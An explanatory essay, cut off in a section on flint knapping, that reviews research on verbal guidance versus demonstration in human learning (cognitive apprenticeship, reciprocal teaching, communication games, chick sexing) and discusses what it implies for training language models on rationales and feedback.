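# What research on expert apprenticeship implies for training AI on verbal guidance

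## What is verbal guidance, and what is it supposed to convey?

Verbal guidance is anything a teacher says or writes to help a learner perform a task, such as a pointer, a rule, an explained step, a reason, a comment on someone's play, or feedback on an attempt. It usually accompanies demonstration, in which the teacher performs the right actions without explaining them. Educational psychologists have studied for decades when verbal guidance helps learners more than demonstration alone. AI researchers now face a similar question, because they can train a language model on correct answers alone or on answers with explanations, commentary or stated reasons.

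Verbal guidance matters least when an apprentice can see the work being done. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987; later an influential book chapter, 1989) draws on Jean Lave's description of a tailoring shop in West Africa, where an apprentice watches the master sew, assembles garments from precut pieces, and only later learns to cut. Watching is productive there because master and apprentice can both see the actions, and because the results show in the garment, where the apprentice can often find mistakes. Reading, writing and chess lack both features. Someone watching an expert reader sees only a person sitting still and turning pages. A chess player may study the board for ten minutes and then move a bishop one square, and an observer can't tell from the move which threats the player saw or which alternatives the player rejected.

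### Hidden structure

The hidden structure of a task consists of the cues, subgoals, causal rules and reasons that produce an expert's actions but that an observer cannot see in those actions. A transcript from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, reproduced in a later article also titled *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Holum, 1991), provides an example. The problem is to find how the roots of two polynomials are related when the polynomials have the same coefficients in reverse order, such as P(x) = x² + 5x + 6 and Q(x) = 6x² + 5x + 1. A root is a value of x that makes the polynomial zero. The finished proof takes a few lines. If r is a root of P, and n is the highest power of x, then Q(1/r) = P(r)/rⁿ = 0, so 1/r is a root of Q, and the same argument works in the other direction.

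A student who reads this proof can check that it is correct and still have no idea why anyone would try 1/r. The spoken version explains why. The mathematician first writes out the quadratic formula for both polynomials and gets little from it. He tries the simplest case, ax + b, sees that the roots are reciprocals, and dismisses this as "not too interesting". Then he sets a smaller goal, to find a pattern in easy examples, and picks polynomials that factor because their roots are easy to track. The pair above gives −2 and −3 for P, and −1/2 and −1/3 for Q. Now the reciprocals look like a clue. When the general argument looks likely to get messy, he goes back to what the word "root" means, and the proof follows quickly. The written proof leaves out the cue (reciprocals), the subgoal (find a pattern), the rule (when you can't see how to solve a general problem, try cases you can compute) and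 the reason for choosing polynomials that factor.

Collins, Brown and Holum called the knowledge behind such choices strategic knowledge and described it as "usually tacit," meaning that experts mostly pick it up through practice without putting it into words. Kirschner and Hendrick (2020) wrote in *"Cognitive Apprenticeship" Revisited* that when a teacher leaves this knowledge unsaid, students may memorize the solution to a particular assignment as a trick and then have difficulty using it elsewhere. A teacher can therefore convey a solution without producing transfer, which is success on problems unlike those in the lesson.

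### Cognitive apprenticeship

As a remedy, Collins and his co-authors proposed teaching mental skills the way masters teach crafts, with experts thinking aloud and teachers withdrawing support as learners improve. They named this cognitive apprenticeship and gave it six methods. In modelling, an expert performs the task and voices the thinking behind it, as in the polynomial example. In coaching, the teacher watches learners work and offers hints, reminders, feedback and new tasks. In scaffolding, the teacher gives learners the support they need for a task they can't yet do alone, then gradually removes it. In articulation, learners state their own knowledge and reasoning, which also lets the teacher see where the reasoning goes wrong. In reflection, they compare their performance with that of an expert or another student. In exploration, they set their own problems and work on them with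 little help.

Only some of this is verbal. Scaffolding, for example, includes the short skis that ski schools give to beginners. The authors also thought the method made no sense for rote tasks, such as learning French conjugations or the periodic table.

Their first school case was reciprocal teaching, which Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown developed in the early 1980s for pupils who could decode words adequately but understood little of what they read. The teacher and pupils silently read a paragraph. Whoever is playing the teacher then asks a question about it, summarises it, clears up anything difficult and, where possible, predicts what will come next. The adult plays the teacher first to model these steps. The pupils then take turns in the role while the adult prompts and corrects them, gradually reducing this help to an occasional hint.

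In one transcript, a group has read that crows can learn a hundred words and imitate a chicken, a dog or a cat. The pupil leading the group includes all these details in her summary. The teacher says they can shorten it, and another pupil suggests saying that crows can imitate other animals. The teacher approves, points out that the text contains a list, and suggests calling the items "animal sounds". A good reader condenses such a list silently, but here the pupil hears it done on a text she has just tried to summarise herself.

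The table illustrates the main kinds of verbal guidance with the same small task, summarising the paragraph about crows. The teacher in the transcript spoke the first and last lines; the other four are invented.

| Kind of guidance | What it can convey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing to a cue | What to notice | "There's a list there." |
| Stating a rule | What to do whenever a condition holds | "When a text lists examples, use one name that covers them all." |
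| Explaining steps | The subgoals and their order | "Find what the examples have in common, name it, then cross the examples out." |
| Giving a reason | Why the action serves the goal | "A summary is for someone short of time, who needs the point and can do without the cases." |
| Commenting on a case | What mattered in a particular performance | "This writer kept the mimicry and dropped the chicken." |
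| Giving feedback on an attempt | Where the learner's own try fell short | "We can shorten that summary a bit." |

The borders between these kinds of guidance are not sharp, but two of them matter for experiments. The first is between rules and reasons. A rule covers the cases its author had in mind, but a learner who knows the reason for it has some way to work out when not to follow it. The second is between feedback, which is about the learner's own performance, and commentary, which is about someone else's. An expert can write commentary on a famous chess game once for thousands of readers, but can't give feedback until a learner has done something. Explained steps are the most common kind of guidance in schoolbooks, mostly as worked examples, which are problems printed with their full solutions for students to study instead of solve.

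### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. Developers set the weights in stages and can use verbal guidance at several of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in web pages, books and articles. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion training tokens for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a model family with unusually open training records. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists three other open models of about that size, which were trained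 on between 15 and 36 trillion tokens.

The stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant use less than a hundredth as much text as pretraining, about 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3* (2025), fine-tuning comes first, followed by tuning on pairs of better and worse answers and then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning repeats the prediction exercise on texts the developers have chosen, typically questions with good answers. At this stage, developers can attach a rationale, a written explanation, to each answer. The model then usually learns to produce the rationale along with the answer, whereas an apprentice listens to an explanation in order to do the job better and isn't marked on reciting it. Only an experiment can show whether practice at producing explanations also makes the model better at the job.

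In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring program or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained this way on about 105,000 prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The grade is usually a single number, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains for training on human preferences. Standard reinforcement learning therefore contains no verbal guidance. For example, a failed proof gets a low score but no comment on the line where it went wrong.

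A model can also use guidance without training. When a user writes a rule or an explanation into the prompt, the text the model takes in before it answers, the answer changes because the probabilities depend on everything in the prompt. The weights don't change, so the rule has no effect next time if the user leaves it out.

### How a model differs from an apprentice

By the time anyone tries to teach a model something, it has already read more than a person could in several lifetimes, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers (Barolo, 2026). Unlike a tailor's apprentice, who arrives knowing little about tailoring, a pretrained model has probably seen thousands of textbooks, solved problems and annotated chess games. An explanation may therefore add nothing, or it may work by bringing out something the model could already do. An experimenter who sees an improvement has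 to ask which of these happened, a question that seldom arises with a ten-year-old learning to summarise.

Training also changes a model through repeated small adjustments. One well-timed remark can permanently change how an apprentice works, but a fine-tuned model generally needs many examples. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* gives the usual range as thousands to millions. Guidance in a prompt takes effect immediately, as a remark does, but it does not last.

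Finally, a model usually cannot question its teacher during training. The texts are fixed in advance, and no one checks what the model has misunderstood before giving it the next one. This removes much of what Collins and his co-authors meant by coaching, and nearly all of scaffolding, which they say requires an accurate diagnosis of the learner's current skill.

There are exceptions. In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a small model asked a larger one five questions. The larger model had instructions to help without revealing the answer. On school mathematics problems that the small models had mostly failed, the chance of at least one correct answer in five tries rose by 85 percentage points for one model and 78 for another. The researchers then trained the small models to ask more useful questions. The teacher's replies were still in the prompt during the test, so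 the gains show that a model can use help on the current problem, but not whether it would do better on the next one without help. In *Knowledge Distillation with Training Wheels* (2025), the student model can use a special action to request help during training, but it receives only the teacher's next token, with no explanation.

### Evidence for the whole package

Anyone borrowing a method from human teaching needs to know whether it works on humans and which part of it works. Early reports on reciprocal teaching described large gains. Collins, Brown and Holum described a pilot study in which poor readers went from 15 to 85 percent correct on comprehension tests after about twenty sessions. Six months later they scored 60 percent, and one more session brought them back to 85. In classroom groups, scores rose from about 40 to 80 percent.

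Those figures compare pupils with their own earlier scores. Comparisons with a control group show smaller gains. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse report *Reciprocal Teaching* (2010) examined 164 studies and found six, with 316 students in all, that met its standards. It rated the effects as mixed. On average the method would lift a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 56th, but individual findings ranged from a loss of 23 percentile points to a gain of 42. The choice of test explains part of the spread. Rosenshine and Meister, in the *Review of Educational Research*, found a median effect size of 0.88 on tests written by the experimenters and 0.32 on standardised ones (an effect size is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations). A plausible reading is that pupils improved most on exercises close to those they had practised,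 and that a smaller part of the gain carried over to reading in general.

Outside reading instruction, the evidence for cognitive apprenticeship is thinner than its popularity suggests. *A Review of Cognitive Apprenticeship Methods in Computing Education Research* (Shah and Soosai Raj, 2024) collected 143 papers that mention it. Only 17 measured any outcome, and only three of those covered all six methods. The results were encouraging. Pass rates rose in several programming courses, and one comparison found a 48 percent gain on the final test over a course with little or no coaching. But the coached course also put more emphasis on the process of solving problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from coaching.

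The same difficulty affects every test of the full package. Collins, Brown and Holum themselves attributed the success of reciprocal teaching to several factors together, including a new idea of what reading is, an expert's example, well-judged support, and practice at criticising as well as producing summaries. A trial that compares the full package with ordinary lessons measures only the effect of the whole package. If each of the six methods can be present or absent, there are 64 possible versions of a course, and such a trial compares two of them. The result would be the same whether the teacher's explanations or the extra practice caused all of the improvement.

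Peng Peng and colleagues pooled 52 studies of struggling readers and statistically compared different combinations of reading strategies. According to the UT Austin College of Education's *Meta-analysis Research Shows Current Approach to Teaching Reading Comprehension is Flawed* (2023), no single strategy came out best, and teaching more of them did not guarantee better results. The combination mattered, and the strategies worked best alongside background knowledge. These findings help narrow down what to teach, but they are less informative about whether the teacher should point, explain or correct.

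Darici, Ohlenburg and colleagues varied the teaching itself in a randomised trial, *Should medical teachers spend more time modelling or coaching students?* (2025). They gave 73 students twelve minutes of ultrasound training, either mostly modelling or mostly coaching. The coached group read moving images better, but not still ones. They had also spent more of the twelve minutes holding the probe, so the extra practice could explain the difference. To test the effect of the words alone, an experimenter has to give two groups the same demonstrations and practice, and change only what the teacher says.

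## When do words teach more than watching, and when do they mislead?

Whether a teacher's remark adds to a demonstration depends on what the learner could have worked out by watching. Usually many rules would produce the same few actions, so the learner has to guess among them. Cognitive scientists model this guessing with probability theory, which lets them compare how much a demonstration and a sentence each narrow down the possible rules.

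### The learner's problem as inference

A learner who gets both experience and advice has two sources of evidence. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, combine them in one formula:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of how the task works, such as the rules of an unfamiliar video game. E is experience, which in their work means the learner's own play but could also be a demonstration. L is language, such as a tip from an earlier player. The left side is how strongly the learner believes the theory after taking in E and L. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner calculates the product on the right for every candidate theory, then scales the results so they add up to one.

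P(T), the prior, is how strongly the learner believes the theory before seeing any evidence. Colas and colleagues assign higher priors to theories with fewer rules. P(E | T) is the probability of what happened if the theory were true. When a player touches a yellow square and dies, this term becomes tiny for every theory in which yellow is harmless. P(L | T) is the probability that a speaker who believed the theory would choose these words. Someone who thinks yellow is deadly may well write "avoid yellow at all cost!", which someone who thinks it harmless almost certainly wouldn't write.

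One sentence can rule out more possibilities than several observations. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used an online game to compare teaching by language with teaching by demonstration. Each object in the game is pink or blue, square or triangular, and filled or hollow, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. If each kind is either good or bad, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible ways to label them. A learner who has seen the value of five kinds still doesn't know the other three, so 2³ = 8 labellings remain. If the teacher writes "filled pink and hollow blue are good", one labelling remains.

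The prior matters too. Suppose the learner has seen only the four filled kinds, and both pink ones were good and both blue ones bad. Sixteen labellings fit. The simplest of them is "pink is good", which is wrong about every hollow object. Say the learner started out thinking this simple rule eight times as likely as the true one. Both rules fit everything the learner has seen, so the odds stay at 8 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule, however many more filled objects the teacher picks up. Now the teacher writes the sentence. If a teacher who believed the true rule would write it one time in ten, and a teacher who believed "pink is good" one time in a thousand, the sentence shifts the odds by a factor of 100. They become 12.5 to 1 in favour of the truth. (These odds are invented, but the arithmetic is the formula's.)

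Taken literally, "filled pink and hollow blue are good" covers only four of the eight kinds. Each of the other four could be good or bad, which leaves 16 possible labellings. The learner can narrow these to one only by assuming that a helpful teacher would have mentioned any other good kind. Much of the efficiency of words comes from this assumption, but it can mislead the learner if the teacher leaves out a good kind.

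### What watching leaves out

In the first experiment that Sumers and colleagues ran with these objects, 208 pairs of players completed all ten rounds. One player in each pair, the teacher, could see which objects won or lost a point but couldn't collect them. The learner saw only the shapes and colours, and had eight seconds a round to steer a figure and pick objects up. After each round, some teachers typed a message to the learner. Others replayed the round themselves while the learner watched. At the end, the researchers asked every learner for the value of all eight kinds of object.

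The researchers used rules of three levels of complexity, measured roughly by the number of feature words in the shortest statement of the rule. "Pink" has one, "filled pink or hollow blue" has four, and the hardest rules had six. Learners did worse as the rules became more complex, but those who received messages did better than those who watched, and the gap widened with complexity. The reported coefficients imply that receiving messages rather than watching multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the middle ones and 3.5 for the hardest.

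The learners' mistakes also fit the formula. With a prior that favours simple theories, a learner who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. Learners who watched did tend to infer simpler rules than the true ones, even at the middle level. But the difference from learners who read messages was only just statistically significant, and at the hardest level both groups simplified. Teachers may have caused some of this simplification, because bonus payments depended on the learner's score and a teacher might reasonably have taught an approximation that was good enough to earn points.

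The demonstrators could perhaps have taught more. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who just performed a task on a grid of coloured tiles with people who performed it to teach an onlooker. The onlooker was unsure which coloured tiles were safe. The people teaching stepped on a wider variety of them and went back over their own path 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups earned the same rewards. Going back and forth over a tile doesn't help with the task itself, so an onlooker has reason to read it as a message that the tile is safe.

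The demonstrators in the object game seldom did anything like this. In a second experiment, three quarters of their replays simply earned the highest score available. Language did better in this game partly because it was compared with demonstrators who played well and left the learner to work out why. Demonstrators could also pick up only particular objects, so no single action could express "pink" regardless of shape.

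### What teacher and learner have to share

The researchers suspected that messages worked because words such as "pink" and "hollow" apply to objects the learner hasn't met yet. In the second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, they hid colour, shape and fill from some of the teachers, who could still see where the objects were and which ones were good. The learners' screens were unchanged. The researchers also left out the hardest rules this time.

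Demonstrators taught about as well as before, since a player can collect the good objects without knowing what colour they are. The writers lost their advantage, and even with one-feature rules their learners scored fewer points over the ten rounds than learners who watched a demonstration. Instead of naming features, these teachers wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which only helps on the screen it describes. They typed more text than teachers who could see the features, and one listed the value of every object in every round. In principle such messages contain more information than a replay, but they give it one object at a time, and the learner still has to find the rule.

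A follow-up with a layout that was easier to describe gave the same result, so clumsy directions alone don't explain it. The players' ratings suggest that demonstrating leaves more of the work to the learner. With moderately complex rules, demonstrators found the game easy but their learners found it hard. When writers could see the features, both they and their learners found it easy.

In an earlier version of the game, how well messages taught depended on what the teacher could see. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost them and triangles did nothing, while colour showed how much a circle or square was worth. When teachers saw what the learner saw, learners averaged 100 points in the final results after messages and 98 after demonstrations. When teachers saw only the value of each object on the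 screen, learners averaged 105 after demonstrations but 59 after messages, the same as people who played without a teacher.

The two groups that tied, at 100 and 98, had learned different things. Learners who watched tended to pick up that circles were good, but not the differences between colours. Only learners with well-placed writers gave the most valuable combination, such as pink circles, its proper weight. Many of those writers mentioned the best objects immediately and the useless triangles late or not at all. Their learners knew less of the task than the watchers did, but knew it more precisely. Sumers and his co-authors suggest starting with demonstrations to show the general behaviour and then using words to correct details.

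Someone who writes explanations for a language model may be in the same position as the teacher with the stripped-down screen. The writer knows which answers are right, but not which features of the text the model has learned to detect.

### Vocabulary that fits

In the object game, every learner already knew the words "pink" and "hollow". In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan tested what happens when learners have no ready word for the feature that matters. Participants sorted three-coloured discs into two categories, with no teacher and only right-or-wrong feedback after each answer. One segment of the disc always determined the category. Half the participants saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange, while the rest saw colours whose names English speakers rarely agree on, such as a greyish pink.

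The two tasks had the same structure and 24 trials each. Participants with nameable colours averaged 84.0 percent correct, and the others averaged 67.7 percent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different pair of deciding colours, the averages were 82.7 and 75.0. Across both runs, 18 of the 100 participants failed to reach 75 percent in the final block of trials, and 16 of them had the colours that were hard to name. Nameable colours also tend to be more vivid, which could explain some of this, so the researchers ran further experiments with colours matched more closely on how easy they were to tell apart. The effect remained large. Their explanation is that a short name makes a hypothesis easier to think of; for example, "It's about blue" comes to mind sooner than a hypothesis about a shade that takes six words to describe.

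*Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) found a weaker effect in children, with an effect size of 0.57 for four- to six-year-olds by the last block of training, compared with 1.06 for adults. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better on the categories that depended on those colours. This is a correlation, and children with large vocabularies may be quicker at such tasks for other reasons, but it fits the idea that a word helps learners only once they know it.

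Most people learn such words without effort. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes a language's vocabulary as thousands of abstractions that earlier speakers discovered and that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Its example is number words, which very few people could invent but nearly everyone picks up along with the rest of the language.

Two people who work together can make new words when the existing ones don't fit a task. Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, asked 49 pairs to build scenes out of domino-shaped blocks. One partner saw the target and typed instructions, and the other placed the blocks. Each scene had two towers, and the same three towers reappeared over twelve rounds. One instructor began with "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" and ended with "upside down U". On average, references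 to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 a scene, and references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Instructions became shorter, and accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy.

The new words suited the task because the same towers recurred, but they suited only the pair that used them. Different pairs' vocabularies grew further apart as the experiment went on, so a builder who joined another pair late might have had trouble with its "long C". Instructors also saw each block as the builder placed it, so they could notice when an expression had failed.

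Language may have won in the object game only because adults already share one. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed that advantage by replacing people with pairs of small neural networks. One network, the teacher, was given the value of each colour and shape. It could send the other, the student, either two demonstrations or a string of up to ten symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Training rewarded the pair whenever the student chose a valuable object.

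When the researchers tested the pair on new sets of values, demonstrations worked better with three colours and three shapes, but symbols worked better with four or more of each. The researchers again explain this by counting the possibilities. Each demonstration was a choice among three objects. Three colours and three shapes make nine kinds of object and 84 possible sets of three, while six of each make 7,140 sets. The number of colours and shapes that might need their own symbol only doubles, from 6 to 12. Each pair had 128,000 practice games to settle what the symbols meant, so the simulation doesn't show that language works without shared meanings.

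Words teach more than watching when teacher and learner share a vocabulary whose terms pick out the features the task depends on. If they don't share a vocabulary, the teacher falls back on pointing at single cases, as the writers with the stripped-down screens did. If they share one that doesn't fit the task, the learner gets a long description of something a good term would have made simple. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance and surgery still rely heavily on demonstration, even though these fields have large specialist vocabularies. Some of what matters in physical skills, such as stone knapping, may have no good name.

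### When silence counts as evidence

A learner who shares the teacher's vocabulary can still go wrong by assuming that the teacher has mentioned everything important. The best-known evidence comes from *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), in which Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy built of coloured pipes. The toy had four functions that weren't obvious: one tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes hid a mirror.

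Their prediction follows from the formula. Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to squeak and light up or only to squeak. Suppose also that a helpful adult who knows about the light would leave it out of a demonstration one time in ten. If the adult shows only the squeak, the odds that the toy does nothing else rise to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. If the adult sets off the squeak by accident, the child learns nothing about the light, because the accident is equally likely whether or not the toy has one. The odds stay even, so it is worth looking further.

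The researchers tested 85 children, mostly four and five years old, in a science museum. Three of the four groups saw the same tube squeak, and they differed mainly in what the adult said and whether the action looked deliberate. The adult then encouraged every child to play and find out how the toy worked.

| What the child saw and heard | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
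|---|---|---|---|
| The adult says "This is how my toy works!" and shows the squeak | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| The same, but the adult then says she has to stop and see to something | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| The adult has "just found" the toy and makes it squeak by accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Taught children also spent 68 percent of their playing time on the squeaker, against 53 percent after the interruption and 38 percent after the accident. They tried fewer kinds of action even within the first minute, so their shorter playing time doesn't account for the result. Comparing the full lesson with the interrupted one comes close to isolating the effect of words, which trials of whole teaching packages could not do. Both groups saw the same demonstration and heard the same introduction, and the interrupted lesson added only a remark that gave children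 a reason to think it was unfinished. But the researchers' statistical test compared the taught group with the other three combined, so it doesn't measure the effect of that remark alone.

In a second experiment, 64 children saw an adult make a toy squeak in one of four situations. On average, they found 0.50 of the toy's other functions when the adult taught them directly, 0.75 when she taught another child, 1.00 when she said to herself that she liked making the toy squeak, and 1.31 when she taught the child's own parent. Children seem to have reasoned that a lesson for another child would also suit them, while a lesson for a grown-up might leave out things they didn't know. They may also have paid less attention to a lesson for their parent, though they learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases.

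Later work suggests that the effect depends on who finds the function. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 preschoolers with a similar toy. For some children, an adult demonstrated a function and said "This is how this toy can be played with!" Others found a function on their own before the adult said the same thing about it. The children who had watched then tried an average of 4.44 kinds of action, compared with 5.75 for those who had found the function themselves and about 6.1 in two comparison groups that heard nothing informative about the toy. Both taught groups spent just over half their playing time on the function the adult had singled out, so the words did mark it as important.

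The evidence has some weak points. The four groups showed no statistically reliable difference in how many other functions they found, although children who had watched a taught demonstration found fewer than children who simply played. The researchers also replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function on their own, which may have left keener explorers in those groups.

### Inherited theories

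Adults can pass on a narrow view in the same way. Researchers in Lille asked 140 students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible designs. Two things determined the speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and extra weight towards the top and right gives it a better start. These partly conflict, because moving a weight outwards to improve the start makes the wheel harder to spin.

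The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. In the 14 chains where students saw nothing else from the previous student, average speed rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Each student also predicted which wheel would be faster in ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing, so understanding did not improve. People can evidently improve a device over several generations by copying and adjusting it, without learning why it works.

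In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student. These theories made no clear difference to speed, and understanding was only slightly better at the end of the chains. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping weights near the axle, 17 got one about the balance of the wheel, 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students with a theory about one effect understood that effect better than students with no theory, and understood the other effect worse.

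This is probably because they stopped building the wheels that could have taught them more. Those who had read about weights near the axle mostly made compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one does. Students who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same gap. This evidence is weaker than that from the toy experiments because the groups were small and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis or assigned the theories at random. The task also had only two effects to learn, so the gain on one made up for the loss on the other. In a task with ten effects, a theory about one could cause losses on the others that far outweigh the gain.

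### When narrowing is the purpose

Teachers often want to narrow what a learner tries, as in Colas and colleagues' example of a forager who warns a beginner never to touch red mushrooms with white spots. Narrowing also does little harm when the teacher's account is complete. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a teacher with enough time would have shown the children all four functions of the toy, leaving little to find. The few students who inherited a theory about both effects on the wheel also narrowed their search, but to compact wheels with some weight off centre, which took account of both effects.

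Verbal guidance misleads when the teacher knows or mentions only part of what matters and the learner takes it for the whole. In the object game, a teacher who writes only "filled pink ones are good" may lead the learner to skip every hollow blue one. False advice, such as a wrong tip in a video game, can likewise keep the learner from the experience that would correct it. In a field where much is still unknown, even the best teacher can't list what a learner might discover by trying odd things.

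A teacher can reduce this drawback by letting learners explore before explaining, as Bonawitz and colleagues suggest, or by making clear how much the guidance covers. Small changes in wording affect how closely children follow a lesson. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, they copy unnecessary steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". The second wording describes one person's habit, so a child can more easily suppose that there are other ways.

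## What in a craft can be told, and what has to be practised?

Players in the object game only had to know which objects to collect, because anyone can steer a figure across a screen. Someone learning a craft also needs manual skill. Researchers have measured how much verbal instruction helps people sex newly hatched chicks and strike sharp flakes from flint. After one minute of reading, novices sexed chicks in photographs more accurately than professionals. Spoken teaching roughly tripled the proportion of successful blows to flint, but nine in ten still failed.

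### One minute on where to look

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but obvious signs such as the rooster's comb appear only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, Japanese specialists worked out how to tell the sexes apart on the first day by looking inside the cloaca, the opening under the tail. Professional sexers can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. The skill was said to take years to learn.

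For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson at work. He was a professional who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They then gave him 18 photographs of cloacas that Biederman had looked at on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference between the sexes. Carlson circled the part that mattered in each one, a bump the size of a pinhead that sexers call the bead. The researchers compared the circled beads and saw that male beads bulge outwards, while female beads are flat or curve inwards. When they sketched the two shapes, Carlson agreed that this was the difference. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but outsiders had to study what an expert had circled to turn this into a rule that a beginner could use.

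To test the rule, the researchers asked 36 students and academics with no experience to sort the photographs twice, telling them that half were male. Between the two rounds, half of the participants spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet on how to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or just above them. The sheet described a male's swelling as round and full, "like a ball or watermelon", and a female's as flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, with sketches of each.

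Participants who read the sheet improved from 60.5 to 84 percent correct, or from about 11 of the 18 pictures to about 15. Five professionals averaged 72 percent on the same pictures. Participants who didn't get the sheet went from 59.0 to 54.1 percent, so a second look alone doesn't explain the improvement. Everyone at one university got the sheet and no one at the other did, which is weaker than random assignment, but the two groups started with almost the same scores.

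The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. For each of the 18 pictures, the researchers calculated the share of each group that got it right, then correlated the two groups' shares across the pictures. A correlation near 1 means that the same pictures were hard for both groups, and one near 0 means that difficulty for one group doesn't predict difficulty for the other. The correlation was .21 before the sheet and .82 after it. Squaring these figures shows that the novices' results predicted 4 percent of the variation in the professionals' results before the sheet and 67 percent after it. The results of two random halves of the professional group correlated at only .57, probably because an average of two or three people is noisy.

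Before reading the sheet, novices mostly assumed that any prominent bead was a male's, so they tended to misidentify males with small beads and females with large ones. Afterwards they judged the bead's shape. The high correlation suggests that professionals judge shape too, but doesn't prove this, because an unclear photograph could mislead people who rely on different cues.

This rule was easy to put into words because it gives a place to look and a contrast that everyone can name. A bulge is also recognisable from almost any angle, whereas people are much slower and less accurate at judging how strongly something curves. Biederman and Shiffrar give a second example, in which NATO soldiers were trained to recognise Warsaw Pact tanks. One sentence is enough for the seven models in their illustration: if the back of the turret is completely rounded, it is a Warsaw Pact tank.

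### What the sheet left out

The comparison with professionals makes the novices look better than they were. A poultry scientist chose the photographs around 1940 to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals never missed the most common types. When each picture is weighted by how often its type occurs in a flock, the expected scores are 84.1 percent for professionals and 89.8 percent for novices with the sheet. Both are well below what professionals achieve at work. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from using photographs, since a sexer who is unsure about a live chick can press gently and watch the bead change shape. In one photograph, a female's inward-curving bead appears to bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong.

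The novices could study the pictures carefully and never had to pick up a chick. A sexer has to hold the bird in one hand, squeeze out the droppings, and open the cloaca with both thumbs and a forefinger, quickly enough not to injure it. The novices also took the second test straight after reading the sheet, so the result doesn't show what they would have remembered a week later.

On average, the professional chick sexers estimated that they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best. At one hatchery in the 1960s, those last few percentage points determined whether a sexer made money. The hatchery paid one cent for every correct bird and charged 35 cents for every mistake, so a sexer with 95 percent accuracy would earn 95 cents on a hundred chicks and be charged $1.75. Breaking even required an accuracy of just over 97 percent.

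Sexers spent most of the later years learning rare types, whose bead shape is hard to make out. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers recognise these by matching them to birds they remember. They suggest that an album of rare types with the important features marked could save a lot of time, since a trainee might otherwise wait months to see a second example. They didn't test whether the album would save time, or whether their sheet would shorten the first 2.4 months.

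None of the professionals remembered seeing diagrams like those on the sheet during training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having an expert check the results. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* describes training in which teachers point out the cues and discuss confusing examples, so schools may have differed. It also quotes a sexer who said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey argues that such experts still rely on particular cues, as fluent readers rely on letters, but no longer notice them. If so, a rule can help a beginner even when the expert no longer thinks of it.

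### Five minutes with flint

A stone knapper makes a cutting tool by hitting a lump of flint, called the core, with a hammerstone to break off a sharp flake. The blow should land on a surface called the platform, close to its edge, where it meets the side of the core at a suitable angle. Ridges on the core help carry the force. The strike is so quick that an onlooker can easily miss all of this.

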